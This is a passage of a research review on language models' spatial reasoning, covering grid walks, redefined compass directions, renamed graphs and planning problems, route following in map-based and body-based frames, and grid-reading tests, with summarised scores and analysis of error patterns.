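*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) added a second stage to the task. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs of words that follow a hidden rule, such as "move two places down", and the model must complete a new pair.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, use the same task with the names of fruits and other foods. In one of their prompts, peach leads to apple, lime to fig, citrus to strawberry, berry to banana, prune to tomato, and lemon to cherry. The question is where pear leads. The walk and the pairs fit this grid:

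```
prune   plum    tomato    ?
pear    berry   cucumber  banana
lemon   lime    cherry    fig
peach   citrus  apple     strawberry
```

Every pair is two columns apart, so pear leads to cucumber. Because the walk never goes directly from pear to berry, the solver has to infer that link from the rest of the grid. The question mark marks a place the walk never visits.

The same grid can be drawn in eight ways, one for each symmetry of the square, and the walk fits all of them. The rule is "two to the right" in the drawing above and "two down" after a quarter turn clockwise, but pear leads to cucumber in every drawing. Matsutani and colleagues point out that an instruction to move right would be ambiguous, so the prompt has to give the rule through examples.

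Lepori and colleagues first tested four models whose internal activity they could examine: three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13B. The models' activity reflected the layout, but their best accuracy on 4 by 4 grids was only about 40%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models did better when the places lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

Both Gemini models reached the highest accuracy the test could measure when the prompt gave every word's coordinates instead of a walk. Their difficulty was in building a usable layout from the walk, not in the rule itself. Telling the models the size of the grid and how the pairs worked also helped, but they still made errors.

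#### Ruling out words already used

The score of 40% is even weaker than it looks, because a model can rule out most of the words by elimination. On a 4 by 4 grid, only eight pairs of places are two steps apart in a given direction, and each word belongs to exactly one pair. The six example pairs use 12 words and the new question uses another. That leaves three candidates, so a model that ignores the walk can guess right one time in three. In the fruit example, one candidate never appears in the walk, which leaves only plum and cucumber.

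If the rule is to move one step, a model doesn't even need elimination. Lepori and colleagues calculate that picking any neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time on a 4 by 4 grid. Results on either rule therefore provide little evidence that the models they could examine used the layout.

Matsutani and colleagues put solved examples before the question to try to make the task clearer. Each example had its own walk and its own random placement of words, so the model couldn't reuse an earlier map. The examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. With 32 examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right without writing out its reasoning. Examples on maps of a different shape from the one in the question also helped the Qwen3 models.

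Solved examples might only teach a model to eliminate words, so the researchers also shuffled the walk in the final question. Shuffling removes the information about which places are neighbours but keeps the words needed for elimination. Three small Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk, which suggests that they gained mainly from elimination.

GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled. When these models chose one of the three remaining candidates on a 4 by 4 grid, solved examples also made them more likely to choose the right one. Elimination can't explain that improvement, so they must have used some information about the layout.

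## Redefined directions and renamed places

Researchers can also tell a model directly that the compass directions have changed, instead of teaching the change by example. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which compares 11 ordinary tasks with versions that follow an altered rule, such as addition in base 9 or chess with the knights and bishops swapped. They expected a model with a general method to do about as well under the altered rule, but worse if it relied on patterns from common cases. The models they tested in 2023 are now several generations old.

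### A compass redefined in the prompt

The spatial task uses 100 rooms, each with three objects on three different sides. One room is a kitchen with a microwave on the south side, a fridge on the west side and a coffee machine on the north side. The model must give the coordinates of every object, using a prompt that defines each direction as a pair of numbers and gives the room's width and height as 500. The first coordinate increases to the right and the second downwards, as in most image-processing software.

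Each object is 250 units from the middle of the room, (250, 250), in a different direction. The coffee machine is to the north. North is normally (0, −1), so the machine is at (250, 0), halfway along the top wall. In the rotated version, the prompt defines north as (−1, 0), which puts the machine at (0, 250), on the left.

| Object | Side | Usual direction | Usual place | Rotated direction | Rotated place |
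|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | north | (0, −1) | (250, 0), top | (−1, 0) | (0, 250), left |
| Microwave | south | (0, 1) | (250, 500), bottom | (1, 0) | (500, 250), right |
| Fridge | west | (−1, 0) | (0, 250), left | (0, 1) | (250, 500), bottom |

The rotated version requires no extra steps. Both prompts list all four directions, and the model only has to look up the right one for each object.

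Wu and colleagues scored the objects' relative positions and counted a room as correct only if all three objects were right. They calculated that random placement would get 16.7% of rooms right. The table gives the percentage of rooms each model got right when also prompted to think step by step. They tested the second-largest version of PaLM-2, a Google model.

| Compass | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | PaLM-2 |
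|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98 | 82 | 85 | 84 |
| North and south swapped | 71 | 66 | 50 | 95 |
| East and west swapped | 23 | 36 | 71 | 80 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 24 | 27 | 30 | 38 |
| Rotated by 180 degrees | 9 | 29 | 49 | 91 |
| Rotated by 270 degrees | 13 | 22 | 11 | 38 |
| Shuffled at random | 13 | 22 | 39 | 54 |

GPT-4 had the best score with the usual compass and the largest drop when the compass changed. Telling it to think step by step raised its score on the usual compass from 79% to 98% but lowered its score on the shuffled one from 34% to 13%.

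#### Checking that the model understood the rule

A model might fail because it overlooked the new definitions, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a simple question that tests whether the model has understood the changed rule. In the spatial task, the model had to state the four directions in the same answer as the objects' coordinates. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 stated the directions correctly for every room, whichever definitions it was given.

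GPT-4 had therefore read the new directions, but it could have passed the check by copying numbers from a few lines earlier in the prompt. The arithmetic check is more demanding because the model must, for example, give the number that follows 11A in base 11. The spatial prompt also omits how a direction affects an object's coordinates, which a model can fill in from its training when the compass is the usual one.

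GPT-4's errors suggest that it often fell back on the usual directions. If it ignored the swap of north and south in the 29% of rooms it got wrong, it would still have placed the objects to the east and west correctly, which on average make up half of the objects in a room. It would then have placed 71 + 29/2 = 85.5% of all objects correctly, and Wu and colleagues report 85.3%. For the east-west swap, the same calculation gives 61.5%, against a reported 57.0%.

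The rotations fit this explanation less well. After a turn of 180 degrees, a model that used the usual directions would put every object on the wrong side. GPT-4 placed 36% of objects correctly. If it had put every object on the wrong side in each room it got wrong, it would have placed only 9% correctly, so in many rooms it must have got some objects right and others wrong.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar axes

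Swapping north and south usually hurt performance the least. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the vertical axis points up instead of down in some plotting software, such as matplotlib, so north is (0, 1), as in the swapped version.

Children also learn to draw graphs this way at school, so the swapped compass is a familiar convention. Familiarity alone therefore doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 loses 27 points on it. The width and height in the prompt may have made GPT-4 treat the room as an image, where the vertical axis normally points down.

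PaLM-2 had a different pattern. It scored 84% with the usual compass and 91% after a turn of 180 degrees, but with 100 rooms that difference could be due to chance. It also did well on both swaps. In all four cases, north and south stay on the vertical axis, and only the signs of the numbers change. PaLM-2 scored 38% on the quarter turns, which move north and south to the horizontal axis.

PaLM-2 passed only 59% of the comprehension checks at 270 degrees, so misreading may explain part of its low score there. But it scored no higher at 90 degrees, where it passed all of the checks.

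Wu and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the strongest model on the usual task was the least robust. The models may have trained on different data, or larger models may rely more on what they learned in training when a prompt contradicts it. Wu and colleagues expect people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, but they did not test anyone.

### Why examples and stated rules gave different results

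GPT-3 did equally well in Patel and Pavlick's original and rotated worlds, but GPT-4 almost always failed with a rotated compass. These results don't conflict, because the two tasks measure different things.

GPT-3's scores had much less room to fall, because they were low even in the original world. GPT-4 started at 98%, with strong habits that helped its performance on the usual compass and hurt it on the redefined ones. The scoring was also stricter for GPT-4, which had to place three objects correctly at once, while GPT-3 had to give one word.

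The way each prompt conveyed the new directions may matter even more. GPT-3's prompt included solved grids, while GPT-4's gave a rule and no solved rooms. In another of Wu and colleagues' altered tasks, two-digit addition in base 9, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% with no examples to 88% with 16, although it still did better in base 10. They did not try examples in the compass task.

The two tasks also differ in whether they require the relations between directions. GPT-3 needed those relations to name a direction missing from its examples. GPT-4 was given all four directions, so it could have placed every object without using the relations between them. That may be why the models did no better on quarter turns, which keep opposite directions opposite, than on the random shuffle. PaLM-2 even did better on the shuffle.

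Researchers don't seem to have rerun the redefined-compass test on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest recent work uses the ordinary compass. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (2025) tests 28 models, including some reasoning models. In its review of the field, *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) concludes from such tests that reasoning models still have trouble when the wording of a question varies.

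Some evidence from outside spatial reasoning suggests that training a model to reason doesn't remove the problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 75% on ordinary questions and 41% on questions that contradicted familiar facts. That model is small, though, and its score is weak evidence of how the largest models would handle a rotated compass.

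### Recognising a renamed map

Place names usually carry less meaning than direction words. Calling a junction 7 instead of 3 changes nothing about where its roads lead. Here are two lists of links between four places:

```
Map 1:  0-1  0-3  1-2  2-3
Map 2:  0-2  0-3  1-2  1-3
```

The lists share only two entries, but both describe a ring. The first ring runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, and the second runs 0, 2, 1, 3 and back to 0. Swapping the names 1 and 2 turns one map into the other.

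In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) tested whether language models can recognise that two graphs are isomorphic, meaning that they match link for link. They generated 400 random connected graphs, 100 each with 5, 10, 15 and 20 places, and paired each one with a copy whose places had new numbers. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to judge whether each pair was isomorphic.

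The researchers wrote the graphs in three ways: as a list of links, as separate lists of the places at either end of each link, and as a matrix of zeros and ones. They also compared a short question with a longer prompt with a definition of isomorphism and a note that the numbers were arbitrary. The table gives the percentage of renamed copies that each model recognised.

| Model | Prompt | List of links | Separate lists | Table |
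|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Short | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | With definition | 11.2 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Short | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With definition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Short | 11.2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | With definition | 31.5 | 39.2 | 4.5 |

In every condition, the models wrongly judged most of the copies to be different from the originals. They were right 91.5% to 100% of the time on another 400 pairs that were different.

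#### A preference for "different"

A program that always answered "different" would get every pair of different graphs right and every renamed copy wrong. Gemini's results almost exactly match this pattern, so they provide no evidence that it compared the graphs. Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for answering "different" from the effect of renaming, because they never showed the models two identical graphs. If Gemini also called those different, the renumbering could not explain that error.

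The other two models sometimes answered "isomorphic", so we can check whether they did so for the right pairs. In three quarters of the non-isomorphic pairs, the graphs had different numbers of places or links, and a model could tell them apart by counting. The fairest comparison is with the remaining 100 pairs, in which both counts matched and each place on one graph had a counterpart on the other with the same number of links.

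With the longer prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrongly classified 12% of these look-alikes as isomorphic, averaged over the three notations, and correctly classified about 15% of the true copies. It could therefore barely distinguish a renamed copy from a graph with the same counts. Llama classified only 1.3% of the look-alikes as isomorphic but about 25% of the true copies, so it did detect some real matches. However, some of its successes may have come from graphs with only five places, whereas the look-alikes had between 8 and 15.

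The models also had little room to work out the answer. The longer prompt limited them to a one-word verdict, and neither prompt included an instruction to reason. The places in two 20-place graphs can be paired in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. Someone solving this by hand would match places that have the same number of links, compare their neighbours, and then check every link, which takes a good deal of writing. How well a reasoning model would do remains an open question.

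Recognising that two maps match is also a different skill from finding routes equally well on both. A model only has to follow the links to find a route on a renamed map, but to judge whether two maps match, it has to work out which place on one corresponds to which place on the other. A better test of whether names affect route finding would ask the model the same question on each map separately and compare the answers.

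### Drawing a map from its links

A model has to do more than give a verdict in Nikitin and Kravchenko (2026), in *PlanarBench*. The prompt lists the links of a small graph, and the model must draw it in typed characters so that no two links cross. For the links A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D, this drawing would be correct:

```
A--B
| /
|/
C--D
```

The test has 199 graphs, no two isomorphic, each with two to seven places. A program checks each drawing and gives full marks if it is correct and its links are straight. Good placement of the letters earns half a mark, and so do correct connections along bent lines. The best of 91 model configurations was GPT-5.2 Pro, with 159.5 points out of 199, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 151 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 144.

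Extended reasoning often helped a great deal. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved from 39.5 points to 95.5, and Moonshot's K2 from 25 to 78. GPT-5 gained nothing from a higher reasoning setting.

The letters are arbitrary, so relabelling a graph creates a new question. Nikitin and Kravchenko say this helps protect against memorised answers, because a model that had seen a drawing would need to recognise the graph under its new letters. They consider this the weaker protection, since matching graphs this small is easy. Their main argument is that few collections of such drawings exist for a model to memorise.

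Each model attempted each graph only once, with one set of letters. The scores therefore show how well models can turn a list of links into a layout, but not whether they would do as well with different letters. Running each graph with several sets of letters would be a simple way to test this.

Scores depended more on the number of links than on the number of places. Averaged over all models, they fell from 92% with one link to 36% with six and 1% with twelve. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because each extra link is another chance for a mistake. But a model that drew each link correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 37% of the twelve-link graphs right, so the links must also interfere with one another. Typed characters make this worse, since they allow diagonal lines at only a few angles.

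### Block stacking under other names

Planning researchers have made the paired comparison that the graph tests lack, by giving a model the same problem twice, once with ordinary names and once with new ones. The problem is usually Blocksworld, a long-established test in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table into towers, one block at a time. The hand can't pick up a block that has another on top of it.

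Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but renames the actions and relations:

| Ordinary name | New name |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block | Attack an object |
| Put down a block | Succumb an object |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome an object from another |
| Unstack a block from another | Feast an object from another |
| A is on B | A craves B |

Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, and the goal is for A to be on B. The ordinary plan is to pick up A and stack it on B. In the renamed version, the goal is for A to crave B, and the plan is to attack A and overcome it from B. Every ordinary plan has exactly one renamed counterpart of the same length. Renaming actions and relations goes further than renaming places, because the new words also hide that the problem is about stacking objects.

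#### From near zero to about half

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of the ordinary problems, 4% of the renamed ones and 2% of those with random strings as names. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-3 solved none of the 600 renamed problems, and its successor Instruct-GPT3 solved seven. In *PlanBench* (2022), a test collection that includes these problems, the team concluded that GPT-4's success on ordinary problems was probably due to pattern matching, because changing the names should not have affected reasoning.

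Reasoning models produced different results. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview a week after its release. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. The random-string problems were also described more formally, so the names alone may not explain the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%.

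In the same paper, the prompt defined each new word. GPT-4 solved only 10% of these problems, though it should have done nearly as well as on ordinary ones if it had translated each problem, solved it and translated the answer back. As with the compass, GPT-4 did not reliably use the definitions in its prompt.

In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), another model dropped the new vocabulary entirely and used the original Blocksworld actions in its plans, much like placing the coffee machine at the usual north.

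#### The choice of new names

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. It always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were badly formed or broke the rules when names were replaced. Because there were only 40 problems, the overall drop is more reliable than the differences between steps.

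Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, compared 15 complete sets of new names on 300 four-block problems. The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 96% of the problems with the original names and between 5% and 47% of the renamed ones, depending on the replacement words.

QwQ did worst when the new names were related, such as "open" and "close" or a set of gardening terms, and better when they were unrelated. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that related words make it harder for the model to override their usual meanings. Compass directions are an extreme case of related words, because each has a fixed opposite and is very common in ordinary text.

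A score on one set of names therefore can't measure how well a model copes with renaming in general. Renaming can also fail to disguise the problem. When random strings replaced the names, QwQ recognised the problem as Blocksworld and translated it back, using about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. A version of the disguised problem was probably in its training data.

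With the other names, QwQ seemed to use the rules to work out what each action did. As it reasoned, its internal activity for the same action became more similar across different names. Inserting activity from later in successful solutions into the early stages of new ones also raised its accuracy, which suggests that the model used what it had worked out.

#### Recent models and larger problems

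The largest recent comparison, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), covers eight kinds of planning problem, with 45 problems of each kind. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp replaced all names, including those of objects, with random strings. Three of the kinds are spatial: Blocksworld, with up to 477 blocks; Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes around a grid; and Transport, in which vehicles make deliveries. Each cell in the table gives the number of problems solved with ordinary names, then with random strings.

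| Problem | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 19, 3 | 21, 12 | 35, 39 | 34, 31 |
| Sokoban | 10, 0 | 15, 7 | 14, 11 | 15, 14 |
| Transport | 16, 9 | 27, 21 | 30, 28 | 30, 34 |
| All eight kinds (360 problems) | 157, 93 | 205, 152 | 233, 203 | 245, 231 |

DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41% fewer problems when names were replaced with random strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer. Conventional planning programs are unaffected by this because they never use the meanings of names. The best one in the study solved 234 problems with either set of names, three more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved with random strings.

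Gemini 3.1 Pro needed more reasoning to reach its result on the disguised problems. In its written reasoning, it regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and a floor-painting puzzle from their rules alone, so it may have drawn on solutions it had seen in training.

After the renaming, Gemini lost seven of the 141 problems it had solved with ordinary names among the four kinds it never identified, and seven of 104 among the four kinds it did identify. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost much more on the kinds it never identified. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that Gemini does not rely only on remembering familiar problems.

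Identifying Sokoban behind random strings requires recognising a renamed structure, which the models in the graph study almost always failed to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash and could reason at length before answering. It could also use the game's distinctive rules, whereas two random graphs can be compared only by their links.

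## Turning viewpoints, larger maps and longer routes

The redefined-compass test gave north a new meaning that stayed fixed for the whole question, but words such as "left" and "forward" can change meaning at every step if they depend on which way the traveller is facing. The model then has to keep track of the frame of reference too, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had to when van Noesel asked it to describe maze routes from the traveller's point of view. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 examine this difficulty more closely, along with the effects of larger maps and longer routes.

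### One route in two frames

A traveller starts at (0, 0), facing up the map, and is given the directions "right 2, forward 1". As in the apple question, coordinates count squares to the right and then up. In a map-based frame, "right" and "forward" always point to the same sides of the map. In the body-based frame that Sidhu and Hockenmaier use, the traveller turns to face each new direction before walking.

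| Step | Map-based position | Body-based position | Traveller now faces (body-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | up |
| Right 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | right |
| Forward 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | right |

The routes separate at the last step, because after a right turn "forward" leads towards the right of the map.

To write this as a calculation, let t be the number of clockwise quarter turns each word stands for: 0 for forward, 1 for right, 2 for back and 3 for left. Let d(0), d(1), d(2) and d(3) be steps of one square up, right, down and left on the map, and let a be the number of squares to walk.

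Map-based: new position = old position + a × d(t)

Body-based: new heading h = old heading + t, minus 4 if the sum is 4 or more; new position = old position + a × d(h)

The body-based version needs only one extra addition per step, but an error in one step can affect later ones. On a fixed map, the order of the steps doesn't matter, so "forward 1, right 2" also ends at (2, 1), and a misread step moves the endpoint without affecting the other steps. In the body-based frame, changing the order changes the endpoint, and a wrong heading rotates the rest of the route.

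### How mistakes add up

Suppose a model tracks each step correctly with probability q, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting an n-step route right is qⁿ.

| Chance of getting each step right | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

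A model that is 99% reliable at each step fails on most 200-step routes, even though its method is correct. At 99.9% reliability, it gets 82% of those routes right. A small improvement at each step can therefore look like a new ability on long routes.

A model may recover from a mistake by correcting a slip in its written steps, or because a second wrong turn cancels the first. Its mistakes may also share a cause. If it follows a wrong rule, it will fail as soon as that rule matters. Scores at each route length can help distinguish a wrong rule, which produces a sudden decline, from occasional slips, which produce a gradual one, as Yamada and colleagues found with GPT-4.

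### Models that forget to turn

Sidhu and Hockenmaier's tests, published in March 2026, cover navigation, locating objects and naming three-dimensional shapes, all from coordinates given as text. Each test has 100 questions. In navigation, a model either follows directions and gives the final coordinates, or reads a list of coordinates and writes the directions. The table gives scores out of 100.

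| Model | Follow a route, body-based | Describe a route, map-based | Describe a route, body-based | Locate an object from the viewer | Locate an object from another object | Name the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 59 | 15 | 30 | 47 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 69 | 6 | 46 | 50 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 100 | 47 | 80 | 54 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 89 | 67 | 96 | 66 | 53 |
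| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after extra training | 82 | 57 | 61 | 87 | 82 | 93 |

Navigation answers had to be exactly right, while the other columns include partial credit. For example, if an object is in front and to the left, the answer "in front" scores 50.

Small models had little trouble with directions on a fixed map. With one solved example, Llama 3.1 8B followed 99% of two-dimensional map-based routes correctly, compared with 33% of body-based ones.

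That 33% is close to the roughly 30% a model would score if it ignored every turn. A quarter of the routes have only one step, and the traveller starts facing up the map, so both frames give the same answer. On two-step routes, the frames agree when the first step is forward, as it is in roughly a quarter of them. On routes of three or four steps, they almost never agree. Five of the six small models scored between 29% and 33%, and the sixth, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 9%.

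The scores by route length support this explanation, but each length has only 25 routes, so any one score could be off by up to 20 points.

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if the model never turns | 100 | about 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100 | 56 | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 72 | 68 | 44 |

Qwen2.5-VL 7B's scores look like those of a model applying the wrong rule. The larger models' scores decline more gradually, as they would if the models applied the right rule but often made errors. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy roughly halves with each step after the first.

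The models' written reasoning shows both kinds of failure. Some models worked out the new heading correctly and then moved as if the traveller still faced up the map. On one longer route, GPT-4o was facing left and had to turn right, so its new heading should have been up. It wrote that it now faced right, which is what "right" would mean if directions were fixed to the map.

A correct answer doesn't always show that the model accounted for turns, either. In one of the paper's examples, on a three-dimensional grid, the directions are right 7, forward 5, up 10 and backward 5. Mistral 7B gave the correct endpoint, (7, 0, 10). A traveller who never turned would also end up there, because the forward and backward steps cancel with or without turning.

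To check whether arithmetic was the problem, Sidhu and Hockenmaier also removed the coordinates and had models translate compass directions into turns. After walking east, for instance, going south means turning right. GPT-4o got 93% of these routes right. Qwen2.5 72B got only 53% and Llama 70B 10%, so those two evidently had trouble with turning itself.

#### Objects and shapes

The same preference for a map with "up" at the top affected the models' descriptions of object locations. Qwen2.5 7B scored 77 when the viewer faced up the map, 52 for right, 44 for left and 38 for down. Like GPT-4 with the redefined compass, it often stated the correct heading but then drew a conclusion that fitted the usual heading.

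Models made a different error when describing one object relative to another. Suppose one block is seven squares ahead of the viewer and another is eight squares ahead. The expected answer is that the nearer block is in front of the farther one, but many models put it behind. That answer would be right if the farther block had a front and faced the same way as the viewer. Some of these errors may therefore come from using a different convention rather than getting the layout wrong, although the prompt specifies the viewer's point of view.

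For the shape questions, the models read up to 199 block coordinates and had to recognise the shape they formed, such as a row, a column or a cube. Weaker models often gave vague answers such as "structure" or "platform", or mistook a cube for a square. Stronger models compared the ranges of the coordinates, which is enough to tell a row from a column.

#### Extra training

Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly after training on 3,000 generated examples. The examples for navigation and object location included written reasoning. The model overtook GPT-4o at following body-based routes and Gemini at naming shapes, but its score for describing map-based routes fell from 69 to 57. The training questions came from the same generator as the test questions, so the gains show that a small model can learn these tasks but don't show that it would handle other spatial problems better.

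Sidhu and Hockenmaier also trained FlanT5, a model with under a billion parameters, which then described 95% of body-based routes correctly. The paper gives its accuracy at following such routes as 80% in one place and 30% in another, with an average distance from the right endpoint of 4.2 squares in both. The 30% figure seems more likely, because at 80% accuracy the wrong answers would be about 21 squares off on average, twice as far as those of most other models.

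Training a model to reason did not always help. A version of Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning followed 15% of two-dimensional body-based routes correctly, compared with 37% for the standard version. Since a model can get 25% from the one-step routes alone, the 15% score probably reflects some other problem, such as answers in the wrong format.

### Larger grids

A larger grid doesn't necessarily require a longer route. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (October 2025), Bai, Cohen and colleagues gave models five simple tasks on character grids of increasing size. In one task, the model has to name the quarter of the grid that contains a single X among rows of dots. A 300 by 300 grid requires no more reasoning than a 10 by 10 one, but it has 90,000 cells to read.

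The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran Claude without extended reasoning and with up to 16,000 tokens of it. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage correct on the five smallest grids, then on the five largest.

| Task | Length of grid side | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the quarter containing the X | 2 to 300 | 80, 22 | 86, 35 | 98, 61 | 98, 58 |
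| Reflect the X across the middle | 2 to 200 | 6, 0 | 14, 0 | 62, 0 | 70, 0 |
| Find the letters nearest to and farthest from the X | 10 to 200 | 44, 0 | 76, 8 | 96, 40 | 100, 16 |
| Find a three-letter word | 5 to 100 | 15, 0 | 73, 0 | 95, 2 | 95, 0 |
| Slide the X until it hits a wall or the edge | 5 to 75 | 28, 8 | 64, 16 | 92, 2 | 88, 20 |

Random guessing would name the right quarter 25% of the time, so GPT-4o was effectively guessing where the X was on the largest grids. The models usually named the quarter that matched the coordinates they gave for the X, but those coordinates were wrong. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from misreading the grid. In the task with the nearest and farthest letters, however, mistakes in the distance calculations caused about half of the errors.

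GPT-4o's score of 6% on reflections in small grids is suspiciously low, since a random guess on a 2 by 2 grid is right a quarter of the time. The model may have numbered the squares differently from the researchers, as in van Noesel's mazes. About 10% of GPT-4o's answers across all tasks were also incomplete or in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

The X became easier to find when Bai and colleagues removed the spaces between the dots. The OpenAI models then received long runs of dots as single tokens, so they had fewer tokens to count. TopoBench's puzzles became easier for some models when each cell had its own token, but solving those puzzles requires every cell, whereas only the X matters in Bai and colleagues' task.

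Accuracy on the sliding task also fell as sequences got longer. On the smallest grids, Claude with reasoning got 88% right with one slide and 32% with six. If each slide had an independent 88% chance of being right, all six would be right 46% of the time. Each score comes from about 50 trials, so the 32% could be off by 13 points either way, and compounding errors alone may nearly account for the drop.

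### Boards that move and turn

SnorkelSpatial, which Snorkel AI launched on 24 October 2025 (*Introducing SnorkelSpatial*), requires a model to track several objects rather than a single traveller. Each question describes a square board with a few particles on it, then lists between 10 and 200 actions. The particles and the board can each move one step or rotate, and the board carries its particles with it. The model must then give an object's final position or direction, either on the map or relative to another object.

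In the published sample, a particle faces south on a board. It moves backward one unit, and later the board rotates by 180 degrees. Moving doesn't turn a particle in this test, so it faces south until the board rotates and north afterwards. Its location is harder to track, because the model has to move it one unit north, which is backward for a particle facing south, and then rotate it to the opposite side of the board's centre.

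Rotating the board can change the answer for every particle, while actions on one particle may be irrelevant to a question about another. Snorkel AI found that the best models at launch did worse as the number of actions grew. Questions about direction were the easiest, probably because they have only four possible answers. The top models had the most trouble naming the numbered tile under a particle, which requires converting a position into a place in a zigzag sequence.

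The leaderboard covers 330 questions. These are some of its latest scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 85% |
| o3 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% |

All the models answered the same questions, so easier tests don't explain the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 made about three mistakes. If the five route lengths are equally common, the average question has 76 actions, and 99% accuracy corresponds to roughly one uncorrected slip in 7,600 actions. The rate per relevant action is higher, because many actions don't affect the answer.

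Nearly half of the 33 models scored between 12% and 15%, surprisingly including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guessing among four directions would account for much of such a score, since it would get a quarter of the direction questions right. Snorkel AI marks a question as wrong if ten attempts produce no valid answer, so failures to respond may have lowered some scores. Snorkel AI has since archived the leaderboard.

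### Described rooms and streets

People switch between two ways of describing a place. A route description follows a walk ("turn left, and the library is on your right"), while a survey description gives the layout from above ("the library is north of the park"). In *On Spatial Reasoning and Perspective Transformation in Language Models*, Zhang and Pratt-Hartmann (2026) trained language models on large sets of automatically generated questions about both. The models learned basic spatial reasoning without fully learning the rules behind it. Their performance when switching perspective also differed significantly from people's, and varied differently between the two kinds of description.

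#### Left of the bed

*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, March 2026) includes 485 questions based on people's written descriptions of roughly 100 photographs of real rooms, along with questions about computer-generated scenes. Some descriptions use compass directions, some use directions relative to an observer or an object, and some mix the two.

DeepSeek-V3.2, by far the largest model in the study, answered 89% of the questions correctly with map-based descriptions and 59% with body-based ones. However, there were only 46 body-based questions, and the two sets had different proportions of easy and hard questions. Comparing scores within each question type avoids the second problem. DeepSeek retrieved stated facts about equally well from both kinds of description (93% and 94%), but on the relative positions of objects, it got 50 of 56 questions right with map-based descriptions and 12 of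 28 with body-based ones.

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but ambiguity may account for some of it. "Left of the bed" can mean the left side for someone lying in it or for someone looking at it from the foot. The study has no human scores to show how often readers agree.

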